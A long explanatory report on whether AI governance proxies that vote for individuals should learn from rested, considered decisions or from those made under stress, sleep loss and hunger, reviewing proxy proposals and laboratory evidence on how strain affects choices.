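# Should an AI governance proxy learn from a person's considered decisions or from decisions made under stress, hunger and fatigue?

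## What a governance proxy is and what it can learn from

A governance proxy is an AI system that learns one person's political preferences and takes part in collective decisions on behalf of that person, who is called its principal. It may cast a vote, rank options or argue for a position. Researchers and technologists have proposed such systems since at least 2018, mostly because people have neither the time nor the attention to vote on everything that affects them. Most of the designs exist only as proposals or in small trials.

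Hardly anyone writes down a full set of political views, so a governance proxy has to infer a person's preferences from records such as past votes, chats, answers to questions, and sometimes reading and shopping habits. People create these records in all conditions. Someone may back a proposal after a good night's sleep and oppose it at the end of a double shift, so a proxy that learns from the rested decisions may vote differently from one that learns from the exhausted ones. The dispute is over the proxy's training mix, meaning which decisions it should learn from, or in what proportions.

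### From data to vote

The clearest working example is Habermolt, a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users. Low and Duys built it during a research fellowship in 2026 and describe it in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. Each agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a memory. On a schedule the user sets, it reviews the open deliberations and joins those on which it is confident it can represent the user. The agents see one another's arguments, some propose statements the whole group might accept, and each agent ranks all the candidates. The statement with the highest overall ranking wins. Users can later edit the opinions their agent gave for them, and the platform then recomputes the result.

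One Habermolt deliberation asked whether to ban social media for people under 15. Low and Duys write that a parent leans towards a ban if the agent interviewing them first asks about children's mental health online, but the same parent leans against it after a question about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. They offer this as an illustration, not a measured effect, but it is plausible, and it means the agent's choice of questions already shapes the record from which it will vote.

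Low and Duys had planned revision as an afterthought but came to think it mattered most, because users seldom returned to check their proxy's positions. They tried an email that pointed each user to the position they were most likely to reject, but getting people to return was still at least as hard as representing them in the first place. If a user doesn't return, an answer they gave while stressed, hungry or tired stays in the proxy's memory and keeps affecting its votes.

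A proxy also needs a rule for when to ask. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give one in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. If a person's past behaviour clearly indicates a position on a new ballot question, the proxy votes without consulting them; otherwise it asks. It can also guess the person's answer to a real or invented question, check the guess, and learn from its errors how often it needs to consult them. The person decides how much of this checking to accept. However, the proxy's confidence measures only how clearly the record points one way. Fifty votes cast late at night, all in the same direction, would make a proxy very confident, so it would vote without asking.

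### Who proposes such systems, and which data they would use

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, came up with the idea of "augmented democracy" in January 2018. His *Augmented Democracy* describes a system in which each citizen has a digital twin, a software model that predicts how that citizen would vote on a bill before parliament. The twin would draw on active data (surveys, questionnaires and, above all, people's corrections of its mistakes) and on passive data, such as what people read online, buy and post. Hidalgo wants these systems to stay unofficial and non-binding for now. He argues for them because turnout in direct democracy is poor. Madrid let residents decide on some €30 million of public investment, and only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. He leaves several design questions open, including whether a stated preference should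 expire.

A trial of the idea, described in Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo's *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used far less data than that. It drew on 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, about 33 each. Each choice was between two policies from a pool of 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers retrained language models on the choices and demographic details of half the volunteers, then used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right about 77 per cent of the time. A model of this sort predicts a person's choices largely from those of other people with a similar profile. The researchers also put the test-retest reliability of the preferences at 95 per cent, but that figure describes the whole sample's ranking of policies, which could stay stable even if individuals' choices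 changed a good deal from one day to the next.

Low and Duys complain that twins of this kind give people no further say in how the twin represents them. The criticism applies to the Brazilian trial but not to Hidalgo's original plan, in which corrections are the most important data.

Schneier and Sanders, in the AI Frontiers excerpt, would have the proxy learn from a person's voting history and past conversations with the AI. They begin with modest uses, such as advice on ballot questions, and treat voting by proxy as much more speculative. Their most ambitious scenario is a legislature of millions of proxies that debate and vote on laws. Such a legislature is the whole proposal in Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025), which would give every citizen an agent trained to reflect their opinions, ethical intuitions and views on how to spend public money. Each citizen would decide how much latitude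 their agent gets.

The most practical plans come from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is an online organisation whose rules run as programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Members propose actions, such as funding a project or changing a rule, and vote on them. According to *About the House of Stake category*, from the blockchain project NEAR, holders of NEAR's tokens gain voting power by locking those tokens up, anyone may submit a proposal, a committee screens it, and both individual holders and endorsed delegates vote in proportion to their stake. Fortune (2026) reports that founders and investors have lost enthusiasm for DAOs and that a small group of large holders often determines the outcome of votes. Giving each member a proxy would not correct that imbalance, because the large holders' proxies would have the same voting power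 as the holders themselves.

NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* scheduled a "delegate agent" for the first quarter of 2026. The first version would vote based on whether a proposal's text is clear and complete, follows the template, and fits NEAR's mission and current priorities. These are the organisation's standards, and they are the same for everyone who delegates a vote to the agent. It would become a governance proxy in the sense used here only after later upgrades let users rate its votes and make their own copy with a private memory. An early commenter on the forum thought it was too soon to trust an agent with much voting power and suggested a cap.

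Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues that frequent voting leads to what he calls decision fatigue. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* quotes his January 2026 post, in which he wrote that people asked to decide something every week join in eagerly for a month, after which their willingness to take part, "and even to stay informed, declines". He suggested using AI to relieve this fatigue, at a scale that supports human judgement. Also in 2026, he proposed personal agents that would infer a person's votes from their writing, conversation history and direct statements. Buterin uses "decision fatigue" to mean a decline in participation, while psychologists use it for the idea that people choose worse after a long run of choices. A proxy that votes for people who have stopped taking part could still learn from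 choices they made while tired.

### Strained, calm and considered

Neither Hidalgo's two kinds of data nor Schneier and Sanders's voting histories and chats record the condition the person was in at the time. A logged vote has a date and a choice. A message may also have a time, but that doesn't reliably show whether the person was tired, since three in the morning is the middle of a night nurse's working day. Passive data probably covers people in every state, since they scroll and shop when tired as well as when rested. Surveys may lean towards calmer moments, because people tend to put them off until they have time. Corrections could lean the other way, because somebody who has just seen a proxy vote wrongly is likely to be annoyed. These are guesses, and without labels nobody can check them from the log alone. What a learner could still infer from such mixed records is a separate technical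 problem.

In this report, a strained decision is one a person makes under acute stress, sleep loss, hunger, fatigue or strong emotion. A considered decision is one a person makes when rested, fed and calm, with information and time to think.

The second definition requires much more than the absence of strain. If a cooperative member sleeps well, eats lunch and then votes on a forty-page budget after reading only its title, the decision is calm but not considered. Many ordinary votes must be like this. A decision can also be strained but well informed, as when a councillor studies a planning file for a month and then votes on it at two in the morning.

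An experiment that keeps half its subjects awake all night and tests everyone in the morning compares strained decisions with calm ones. A study that gives people facts and a week to think before they choose again measures the effect of information and thought, which may have nothing to do with sleep or hunger. Because these are different effects, it would be a mistake to add them together and call the sum the benefit of considered judgement.

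A builder who threw out every decision made under strain would be left mostly with calm but hasty ones. To collect many considered decisions, someone would have to arrange for them by giving people background material and an unhurried interview. The Habermolt example shows how much the interviewer then contributes. Schneier and Sanders raise a deeper worry in the AI Frontiers excerpt. They describe a view, which they trace to Aristotle, that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having them for an AI to find. If that is right, then on many issues the person has never made a considered decision, so the record contains none.

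### Delegate and trustee

Political theory has an older distinction that helps here, between representatives who follow their constituents' instructions and those who use their own judgment. In November 1774 Edmund Burke defended the use of judgment to the electors of Bristol, who had just sent him to Parliament. The city's other member favoured letting voters bind their representatives by instruction. Burke said that constituents' wishes should have great weight with a member, but that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Part of his argument was that members hear the debate and voters hundreds of miles away do not, so a binding instruction decides the matter before anyone has discussed it.

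Burke was describing a trustee, who uses their own judgement about what serves the people they represent. A delegate does what those people ask for or would do themselves. Hidalgo's twin is designed as a delegate, since its only task is to predict its user's vote. Lavi also uses the word "delegate", but compares the agent to a lawyer whom the citizen hires for expertise, and says explicitly that the aim is not to create political clones. That agent is at least partly a trustee.

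Strain makes the distinction between delegate and trustee harder to apply. In Bristol the member and his voters held the competing opinions, but here one person holds both. A proxy that has learned only from rested decisions may vote against what its exhausted principal would choose. It then acts as a delegate of the rested person and a trustee over the exhausted one, and its builder can truthfully call it either. The term "delegate" also becomes ambiguous, because it could mean a proxy that votes as people would or one that votes as they ask. Someone may ask on Sunday for a vote that they would not cast on Thursday.

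Bristol's voters could vote Burke out if they disliked his decisions, and by 1780 he had so little support in the city that he withdrew from the election. A principal can correct a proxy only by checking what it did, and most of Habermolt's users did not come back to check.

### Prediction, error and authority

Arguments about which decisions a proxy should learn from often confuse three questions: what the person would actually choose (prediction), whether strain makes them choose worse by their own aims (error), and which decision should count (authority). These questions are distinct even in an ordinary vote.

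Ana is a nurse who lives in a housing cooperative that is voting on a rule to close the courtyard at ten in the evening. On Sunday, rested and with the text in front of her, she opposes the rule. By the time the ballot closes at midnight on Thursday, she has worked four nights and her neighbours have woken her twice, and she would vote in favour.

"In favour" correctly predicts Ana's vote on Thursday, and a proxy that had learned only from Ana on Sunday would get it wrong. Anyone can check this by letting her vote and comparing her vote with the prediction.

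Suppose the rule would also lock the laundry room, which opens off the courtyard and which Ana uses after late shifts. On Thursday she skims past that clause. On both Sunday and Thursday, she would rather keep the laundry room open than have quiet evenings, so her tired vote is an error by her own standards. Without the clause, the prediction would be the same, but there would be much less reason to call her vote an error. She would have read the rule correctly and given quiet more weight than she did on Sunday. The rested Ana may even be the one who is wrong, because she has forgotten what it is like to be woken at noon after a night on the ward.

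If the clause is put back, Ana's Thursday vote is a mistake, but the cooperative still counts it, because members do not lose their votes by misreading the agenda. Her right to decide therefore produces a different answer from the one her aims favour. A proxy complicates this further, because on Sunday Ana might have told it to ignore anything she says during a run of night shifts. Whether that instruction still binds on Thursday, when she is awake, angry and telling it to vote yes, is a question about authority, and the proxy cannot settle it from her past votes, however many it has. Low and Duys acknowledge a version of this problem when they grant that an agent may know a person's preferences well and still lack any mandate to act on them.

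The three questions also need different tests. A developer who reports that a proxy matches its principal's votes nine times in ten has answered only the question about prediction, and only for the kind of votes used in the test. If those were Ana's Thursday votes, the proxy may be accurately copying her mistakes. A developer who tests on her Sunday votes instead has already decided that the proxy should represent her Sunday judgment.

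## Laboratory experiments on acute stress and sleep loss

Researchers test whether strain changes people's choices by stressing some volunteers or keeping them awake, leaving others alone, and giving everyone the same task. A difference between the groups can have several explanations. Suppose 30 per cent of rested people accept a gamble and 40 per cent of sleep-deprived people do. The sleep-deprived group may be answering more randomly, which alone would pull any rate towards 50 per cent. They may have a bias, such as overrating long odds. If they see the result of each round, they may be learning less from it. Or they may like gambling more when they are tired. A governance proxy would have a different preference to represent only in this last case.

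### How researchers cause stress and check for it

The usual way to induce stress in the laboratory is the Trier Social Stress Test, in which a volunteer gives a speech and does mental arithmetic in front of people who show no approval. Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, put 120 Chilean students through it in front of a video camera and three judges. The main alternative is the cold pressor test. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, had people hold an arm up to the elbow in water at 0 to 4°C for three minutes. On control days the water was lukewarm.

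Under acute stress, the sympathetic nervous system acts first, releasing adrenaline and noradrenaline and raising the heart rate. A slower response runs from the hypothalamus through the pituitary to the adrenal glands, which release cortisol. According to *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024), cortisol peaks about 20 to 30 minutes after the stressor, so a task that starts immediately tests people in a different physiological state from one that starts half an hour later.

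Experimenters check whether a procedure caused stress by recording heart rate, measuring cortisol in saliva or blood, and asking volunteers how they feel. These measures don't always match. When Reyes and colleagues grouped their students by cortisol response, the strong and weak responders reported similar rises in anxiety. Researchers also disagree about whether the cold pressor test, which uses cold water, raises cortisol. Parslow and Rose (2022) write in *Stress and risk* that the plain version of the test triggers no cortisol response, but cortisol clearly rose in Sokol-Hessner and colleagues' volunteers. Forbes and colleagues write that the test produces a weaker response than the speech test, which fits those data better.

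The usual explanation of how stress could affect decisions involves the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which people use to hold information in mind and control their attention. Stress hormones act strongly on this region. Reyes and colleagues describe a proposal that stress quickly reduces activity in the brain regions that support deliberate, inward attention and shifts resources towards vigilance and action. In their meta-analysis *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) found that stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ways of thinking.

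It is less certain that impaired control leads to different choices. In a separate paper, Shields (2016) cites evidence that stressed people fall back on habit, but Forbes and colleagues point to a recent replication that found no such effect. They also note that the stress hormones may have opposite effects. Giving people hydrocortisone has made them keener on immediate rewards, while a drug that boosts noradrenaline has been associated with more far-sighted choices.

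### Stress and choices about money

Forbes and colleagues studied delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Researchers usually calculate the reward's present value as V = A / (1 + kD), where A is the amount, D is the delay and k is the person's impatience. Someone with a k of 1 per month values €40 in a month at €20 today. If stress raised k to 2, the €40 would be worth about €13 today, and the person would take €20 today rather than wait.

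A meta-analysis pooled 11 experiments, with 14 separate comparisons and 1,097 people, in which researchers induced stress and then measured impatience through choices about money within two hours. The average difference was −0.18 standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning more impatience under stress. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.57 to 0.20, which includes both zero and a moderate rise in impatience. Much of that uncertainty came from one Chinese study of 60 people that found a very large effect. Without it, the estimate was −0.03 and the interval narrowed to between −0.17 and 0.11. The type of stressor, the volunteers' sex and whether the money was real made no significant difference, but there were too few studies to test these properly.

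A 2014 meta-analysis reported a moderate-to-large effect, but only a minority of its 16 studies stressed people in a laboratory. Others used questionnaires about people's stress levels or past hardships. Poverty can make a person both stressed and eager for cash now, so a correlation between stress and impatience in these studies can't show that stress caused the impatience.

An average near zero can also hide changes in individuals. In one of the pooled studies, with 113 men, those who generally found life stressful became more patient after the stressor, while the others became less patient. This subgroup result comes from a single sample and may not hold up. Still, a proxy represents one person, so knowing that the changes average out across many people would be little help to its builder.

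Sokol-Hessner and colleagues point out that someone may gamble less because they dislike uncertainty, dread losing, or are choosing less consistently. Most researchers have only counted how often people gamble, which doesn't show which reason applies. To distinguish these reasons, Sokol-Hessner's team tested 120 people on two days, about five days apart. Each day, each person had an even chance of getting cold or lukewarm water, then made 150 choices between a 50:50 gamble and a guaranteed amount, with real money at stake.

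They fitted three numbers to each person's choices. The first, ρ, sets how value grows with the amount, so a gain of x dollars is worth x^ρ. The second, λ, multiplies losses, so a loss of x dollars counts as −λx^ρ. The third, μ, measures how consistently the person chooses the option they value more. The model gives the probability of gambling as 1 / (1 + e^(−μd)), where d is the value of the gamble minus the value of the sure option. When μ is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either option, and when μ is high, they nearly always choose the one they value more.

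Without stress, the averages were 0.92 for ρ, 2.22 for λ and 25.9 for μ. Someone with those values would risk losing $10 only for an equal chance of winning about $24 or more. After the cold water, the averages were 0.92, 2.19 and 25.8. The confidence intervals are consistent with changes of at most about 6 per cent in ρ, 13 per cent in λ and 17 per cent in μ. Returning for a second day had a larger effect than stress, making people about 16 per cent more averse to losses and about a third more consistent. For simple gambles with known odds, the experiment is good evidence that stress neither makes choices noisier nor generally changes preferences. It provides little evidence about learning, because every gamble had the same stated odds.

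Parslow and Rose reached a similar result with a different stressor. They registered their analysis in advance and put 194 people through either a group version of the speech test or a control condition. Everyone then worked through lists of choices between two coin tosses, in which the riskier toss improved at each step. A consistent person switches to the riskier toss once and stays there, so any switch back is an error. Random errors can make a person look more cautious than someone with the same taste for risk who makes no errors.

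Allowing for such errors, Parslow and Rose found no significant change in attitudes to risk, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no change. In an exploratory analysis, women seemed slightly more cautious under stress, but the evidence was inconclusive. People with lower cognitive scores made more errors, and stress did not significantly widen the gap. The experiment had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a much smaller one. *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes* also reports no significant effect of stress on attitudes to gambles with unknown odds, again with Bayesian support.

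The main evidence on the other side is Starcke and Brand's 2016 meta-analysis, which, according to *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*, covered 32 laboratory studies of stress and decision-making. Starcke and Brand found that stress had a small overall effect of 0.17 standard deviations towards choices that were riskier, more reward-seeking and less advantageous. The effect was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy and 0.01 in other tasks. A greater taste for risk should appear in both kinds of task, so the pattern looks more like people making worse decisions, whether because they learn less from results or because their choices become more random. Parslow and Rose report that Starcke and Brand found no significant role for timing, sex or age.

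### How small studies gave an impression of agreement

Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues (2016), in *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk*, gave 14 Japanese men the speech test while 12 others read newspapers. Two hours later, all of them chose between sure amounts and gambles. There were six kinds of choice, because each involved either gains or losses and the gamble was on average better than, worse than or equal to the sure amount. The stressed men gambled less in one of the six, gains with equal average payoffs, where playing safe did not lower their average winnings.

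The abstract says that stressed participants made fewer risky choices only in the gain domain, but it omits the restriction to equal payoffs. A review that cites the study for an effect of stress on risk-taking also omits the other five kinds of choice.

The sample size is also a problem. Yamakawa and colleagues took the effect size from an earlier study and calculated that 24 people would be enough to detect an effect that large. But a small study usually reaches statistical significance only if its result happens to be large, so published effects from small studies tend to be too big. An experiment planned around an inflated effect recruits too few people, so it will usually miss the true effect, and will exaggerate it when it does find it. The earlier study had also found more caution 5 and 18 minutes after stress but more risk-taking at 28 minutes, while Yamakawa and colleagues found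 more caution at two hours. Both studies found that stress affects risk-taking, but there is no simple account of how.

Parslow and Rose's table of 16 earlier experiments shows the same thing on a larger scale. Five found no significant effect, and five found more risk-taking, some only in a subgroup or at one point in time. Three found more caution, and three found both, depending on the gamble, the timing or the person's sex. A writer could truthfully cite 11 of the 16 as evidence that stress affects risk-taking, but the direction of the effect differs among them.

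Comparing subgroups can be misleading even when researchers assign people to conditions at random. Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014), in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, tested 75 people and exposed 55 of them to a stressor. In Parslow and Rose's summary, risk-taking rose only among those whose cortisol rose, and only for gains. The researchers assigned the stressor at random, but they couldn't assign the cortisol response, so people who respond strongly may differ from the rest in other ways that affect how they gamble.

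Some apparent effects of stress on preferences may be effects on learning. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?*, stressed 28 male students by filming them with a hand in ice water and making them sing, and compared them with 29 others. In one task, the students ran an imaginary oxygen plant on Mars. They were not told that one option produced more immediately but lowered later output. Stressed students chose the long-term option less often. Yang and colleagues call this a loss of focus on long-term rewards, but the stressed students could equally have been slower to learn how the plant worked. In a separate betting task, stressed students also adjusted their stakes less closely to the odds, which could be due to noise, inattention or changed attitudes to risk.

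### Stress and confidence

Reyes and colleagues tested whether stress can make people worse at telling which of their choices are good, even when they choose as well as ever. From their 120 students, they picked nine with a strong cortisol response, nine with a middling one and nine with a weak one, and invited them back a year later. On each of 320 trials, a student saw two brief displays of striped patches, said which display contained a patch with higher contrast, and rated their confidence.

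All three groups were right about 83 per cent of the time, and their average confidence was about the same. The groups differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Reyes and colleagues scored this on a scale where 0.5 means confidence carries no information and 1 means every correct answer gets more confidence than every wrong one. The weak responders scored 0.78, the middle group 0.73 and the strong responders 0.68.

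If something similar holds for votes, a proxy that asks "how sure are you?" would learn less from the answer on a stressful day, and people would find it harder to say afterwards which of their decisions the proxy should ignore. That is a big extrapolation from a task that used striped patches. The experiment also did not assign anyone to be stressed. In the second session, the only deliberate stressor was an experimenter coming in halfway through to say there was a problem with the student's responses. Reyes and colleagues argue that the laboratory itself stressed the strong responders, whose heart rates varied more in the first half. But with nine people in each group, some other difference between the groups could explain the scores.

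### Staying awake and sleeping too little

Sleep researchers use either total deprivation, keeping people awake for a night or more, or restriction, limiting them to a few hours of sleep on several nights. Restriction is closer to how a shift worker or new parent sleeps. Both can cause lapses of attention, in which a person responds late or misses something, so a choice made during a lapse is weak evidence of what the person wants.

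*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 2,276 people, all published since 2014. Sixteen studies linked sleep loss to poorer decision-making, and six found no significant effect. Three of those six concerned economic choices, such as waiting for a larger reward. The review did not estimate an average effect, and its counts give small studies as much weight as large ones. It also grouped together different outcomes, including riskier gambling, cheating and poor decisions in simulated driving. Riskier gambling is not necessarily a mistake. In one of the studies, a night without sleep changed people's strategy but not their underlying attitude to risk.

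The amount of sleep lost didn't predict the harm in any simple way. Three of the studies compared several short nights with one night of no sleep. In one, people took more risks after the short nights but showed no significant change after the sleepless one. In another, the short nights impaired people's ability to combine several pieces of information more than the sleepless night did. In a further study, losing one hour a night made no difference. Sex may matter too. One team found that sleep loss made men take more risks and women more cautious, and these effects would partly cancel out in an average.

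In Xu, Wang and colleagues' (2024) *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, 37 male students stayed awake for 36 hours and played a dice game seven times. In each of 18 rounds, they bet on one, two, three or four numbers. A bet on one number won or lost 1,000 yuan, with an average loss of about 667. A bet on four numbers won or lost 100 yuan, with an average gain of about 33. After 20, 32 and 36 hours awake, the number of good bets minus bad ones was lower than at the start. Students were as likely as before to stick with good bets after winning with one, but less likely to switch to a good bet after losing with a bad one.

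The timing of the decline gives reason to doubt Xu and colleagues' conclusion that sleepless people make poor use of negative feedback. The decline was already significant after eight hours, at three in the afternoon, before any of the students had missed sleep. It was significant at every later test except the last, when they had been awake longest. No rested group played the game seven times for comparison, so boredom or familiarity may explain part of the change.

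The study also reports that weaker attention partly explained the riskier betting, though this link was only just statistically significant. It measured attention by how fast students responded to a square on a screen, but left out responses slower than half a second, which are the clearest lapses. The results fit with poorer learning and slower reactions, and give little reason to think the students had come to prefer bad bets.

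Sundelin, Bayard and colleagues (2019), in *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback...*, tested 25 people twice without giving them feedback, once after two nights of about four hours' sleep and once after two nights of about eight. Participants received, for example, 500 kronor and could accept part of it or gamble for all of it. The sure option was sometimes worded as "keep 200" and sometimes as "lose 300". Both wordings describe the same outcome, but people gamble more when the wording mentions a loss, which psychologists call a framing effect.

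After short nights, participants felt much sleepier but gambled about as often as when rested (37 per cent of the time against 40 per cent). The framing effect did not change significantly either. In both conditions, people gambled more when the chance of winning was low, a sign that they gave small chances too much weight (probability weighting). Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference and no difference, favoured no difference on all three measures, most strongly on probability weighting. Participants also did equally well on check questions where one option was plainly better, so there was no sign that short sleep made their choices more random. But the sample was small, and everyone took the test in mid-afternoon, when sleepiness may do less harm than at three in the morning.

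Sundelin and colleagues suggest that many earlier studies mistook poor learning from feedback for a greater appetite for risk. They cite three small studies in which a night without sleep had no effect on gambling when there was no feedback. But one of those studies found that longer sleep restriction did increase risk-taking without feedback, and two other teams found that sleepless people became more drawn to gains. If the explanation is broadly right, poor learning from feedback matters less in a one-off vote, where no result arrives in time to learn from, than when someone revises their position over months of debate.

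### Moral reasoning on the night shift

Tests of moral reasoning are the laboratory tasks closest to politics. In *Moral decision-making at night...*, Sunde, Harris and colleagues (2024) studied 30 young adults, mostly students, who worked simulated night shifts in Norway. At 3:30 a.m., and again in the daytime after recovery sleep, participants read five moral dilemmas, rated 12 considerations for each, and ranked the four that mattered most.

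The average score for reasoning from general principles of justice and fairness was 51.3 by day and 45.9 at night. The score for reasoning from rules and social order rose from about 23 by day to 26.8 at night. The score for personal interest hardly changed, so the tired participants did not become noticeably more selfish. The shifts occurred under both warm and blue-enriched light. The principles score was significantly lower than by day only under warm light, but the difference between the two kinds of light was not significant.

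Sunde and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. Military cadets slept only two and a half hours a night for five days, and their reasoning became more rule-focused and less principled. The broader evidence is mixed. In one study, 53 hours awake slowed people's responses to emotionally difficult dilemmas but not to impersonal ones. In another, a single night without sleep had no such effect.

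Noise is a poor explanation for the Norwegian result, because the rule-based score rose while the personal-interest score stayed flat, and Sunde and colleagues excluded test papers with too many meaningless answers. Familiarity with the dilemmas is harder to rule out, because the daytime test always came after the night tests, when participants had usually seen the dilemmas before. If the shift is real, it could be a loss of reasoning ability or a temporary change in what people care about.

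The test cannot be used to distinguish these, because its scoring rests on a theory that ranks principled reasoning above reasoning from rules. A resident who wants a council to apply its parking rules to everyone would get a low score even after thinking hard about why. The scores also describe which considerations people found important, not which action they chose, and two people can weigh a dilemma differently but vote the same way.

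### From gambling students to voters

Most participants in these experiments were young and healthy. Average ages in Forbes and colleagues' pooled samples ranged from about 19 to 28. Xu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Yamakawa and colleagues tested only men, and Sundelin and colleagues excluded heavy coffee drinkers. A nurse who has worked night shifts for ten years might have adapted to lost sleep or might be worn down by it, and we can learn little about which is true from a student who slept badly for two nights.

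The stress was also brief and usually unrelated to the decision. Forbes and colleagues suggest that effects could be stronger when the two are related. In politics, stress and the decision are often related, as when a tenant facing eviction votes on rent control. Longer stress may also have different effects. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found that a few minutes of cold water did not make people more averse to risk, but they mention another experiment in which eight days of extra cortisol did.

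Laboratory gambles, which fit on one screen, have stated odds and affect only the player, leave out much of what can make a vote hard, such as pages of text, uncertain consequences and harm to other people. Even within the laboratory, results for gambles may not carry over to decisions that involve others. In *The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, unstressed people put similar amounts of money into gambles and into trusting a partner, but stressed people put more into the gambles.

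Stress impairs working memory but leaves attitudes to simple gambles largely unchanged, perhaps because such gambles require little memory. If so, a stressed voter would be more likely to lose track of a clause in a long policy than to change political values. This is only an inference, because in none of these experiments did people vote on the same policy both when rested and when strained, which is the comparison that a proxy's builder would most need.

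## Laboratory experiments on hunger and emotional arousal

Hunger is easy to manipulate, so researchers can test the same person fasted one week and fed the next. Several experiments have used this design, but their results conflict. Hunger made people much less patient in one experiment and more patient in another, and it hardly changed their patience in a third.

### Waiting for chocolate, money and music

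Skrynka and Vincent (2019) report the largest effect in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*. They tested 50 people on two mornings, once after a ten-hour fast and once within two hours of eating. Each person chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one an hour to a year later. The rewards were hypothetical chocolate bars, money and music downloads.

Skrynka and Vincent used the same discounting formula as the stress studies and reported its half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its value. For chocolate, the median half-life fell from 35 days when people were fed to 3 days when they were hungry. For money it fell from 90 days to 40, and for music from 40 days to 12. The effects were 1.30 standard deviations for food, 0.63 for money and 0.62 for music. On average, the logarithm of the discount rate rose about a quarter as much for money and music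 as for food. Because music, unlike money, can't be exchanged for food, the music result suggests that hunger makes people somewhat more impatient in general.

*Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* (Downey, Haynes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed experiments on people and animals deprived of food, water, sleep or drugs. The only human study of food or water deprivation it included was Skrynka and Vincent's. The review gives that study's effects as 1.73 for food and about 0.83 for the other rewards, but its measure should give slightly smaller values than the original one, so Skrynka and Vincent's own figures are safer. There is also some evidence with real food. According to *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, people who ate soup first were more willing to wait for a larger amount of apple juice.

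De Ridder, Kroese and colleagues (2014), in *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, found that hungry students were more willing to wait for large sums of money. Forty-six Dutch students fasted overnight, and half of them ate breakfast before the tests. For large sums, the hungry students had a median discount rate of 0.004 per day, compared with 0.010 for those who had eaten. At those rates, €80 in 100 days is worth about €57 today to a hungry student and €40 to a fed one. The groups did not differ significantly on small or medium sums.

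Skrynka and Vincent suggest that the conflict may arise because the Dutch experiment compared different people instead of testing the same people twice. With about 23 students in each group, a few unusually patient students could produce a difference, and only one of the three comparisons was significant. Skrynka and Vincent also write that the hungry Dutch students discounted food less, but that experiment measured discounting only for money. The delays also differed. The shortest delay in the Dutch experiment was a week, by which time everyone would have eaten, while Skrynka and Vincent included delays of an hour.

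But testing the same people twice does not always reveal an effect. *Short-Term Fasting Selectively Influences Impulsivity in Healthy Individuals* (Howard, Roiser and colleagues, 2020) tested 33 women after a 20-hour fast and again when fed. Their average discount rate for money was 0.06 after fasting and 0.07 after eating, not a significant difference. These women believed the experimenters would pay out one of their choices, whereas Skrynka and Vincent's volunteers knew they would receive nothing. The results may conflict because people who know they are in the hungry session, and have no money at stake, act out the impatience they think hunger causes. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

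### Gambling while hungry

De Ridder and colleagues' best-known result comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players repeatedly draw cards from four decks and have to learn from the results which decks are better. Two decks pay €100 a card, but their penalties lead to a net loss of €250 over ten cards. The other two pay €50 a card but have smaller penalties, so players gain a net €250 over ten cards.

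In an experiment with 30 students, those who were hungry took an average of 33.4 of their last 60 cards from the good decks, compared with 25.9 for those who had eaten breakfast. In another experiment, with 50 women, half rated how much they would like various snacks and the other half rated the snacks' prices. The first group reported more appetite afterwards, though not significantly more hunger, and took an average of 28.9 cards from the good decks, compared with 22.1 for the second group. De Ridder and colleagues conclude that moderate hunger and appetite improve complex decisions.

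However, a player who drew at random would take 30 good cards out of 60 on average. In the snack experiment both groups did worse than that, and the group with more appetite was closer to random. Choosing more randomly would produce the same result. In the breakfast experiment the hungry students beat chance only slightly, and judging by the reported averages, the difference between the groups would probably not have been significant without an adjustment for body mass index.

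Players in the Iowa task have to learn the risks as they go. Van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2023) tested whether this matters in *Gambling on an empty stomach*. They gave 32 people two kinds of gamble, once after a 14-hour fast and once after a full breakfast. In the first kind, the screen showed the odds and the amounts. In the second, people learned by trial and error what four symbols paid. Two symbols paid 65 points on average and two paid 35, and in each pair one symbol's payments varied much more than the other's.

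When fed, people tended to pick the more variable symbol in the high-paying pair and the steadier one in the low-paying pair. When hungry, they split their choices more evenly in both pairs, although only the change in the high-paying pair (about half a standard deviation) was significant on its own. Hungry people were just as good at choosing a high-paying symbol over a low-paying one, which they did more than 90 per cent of the time, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the more even split.

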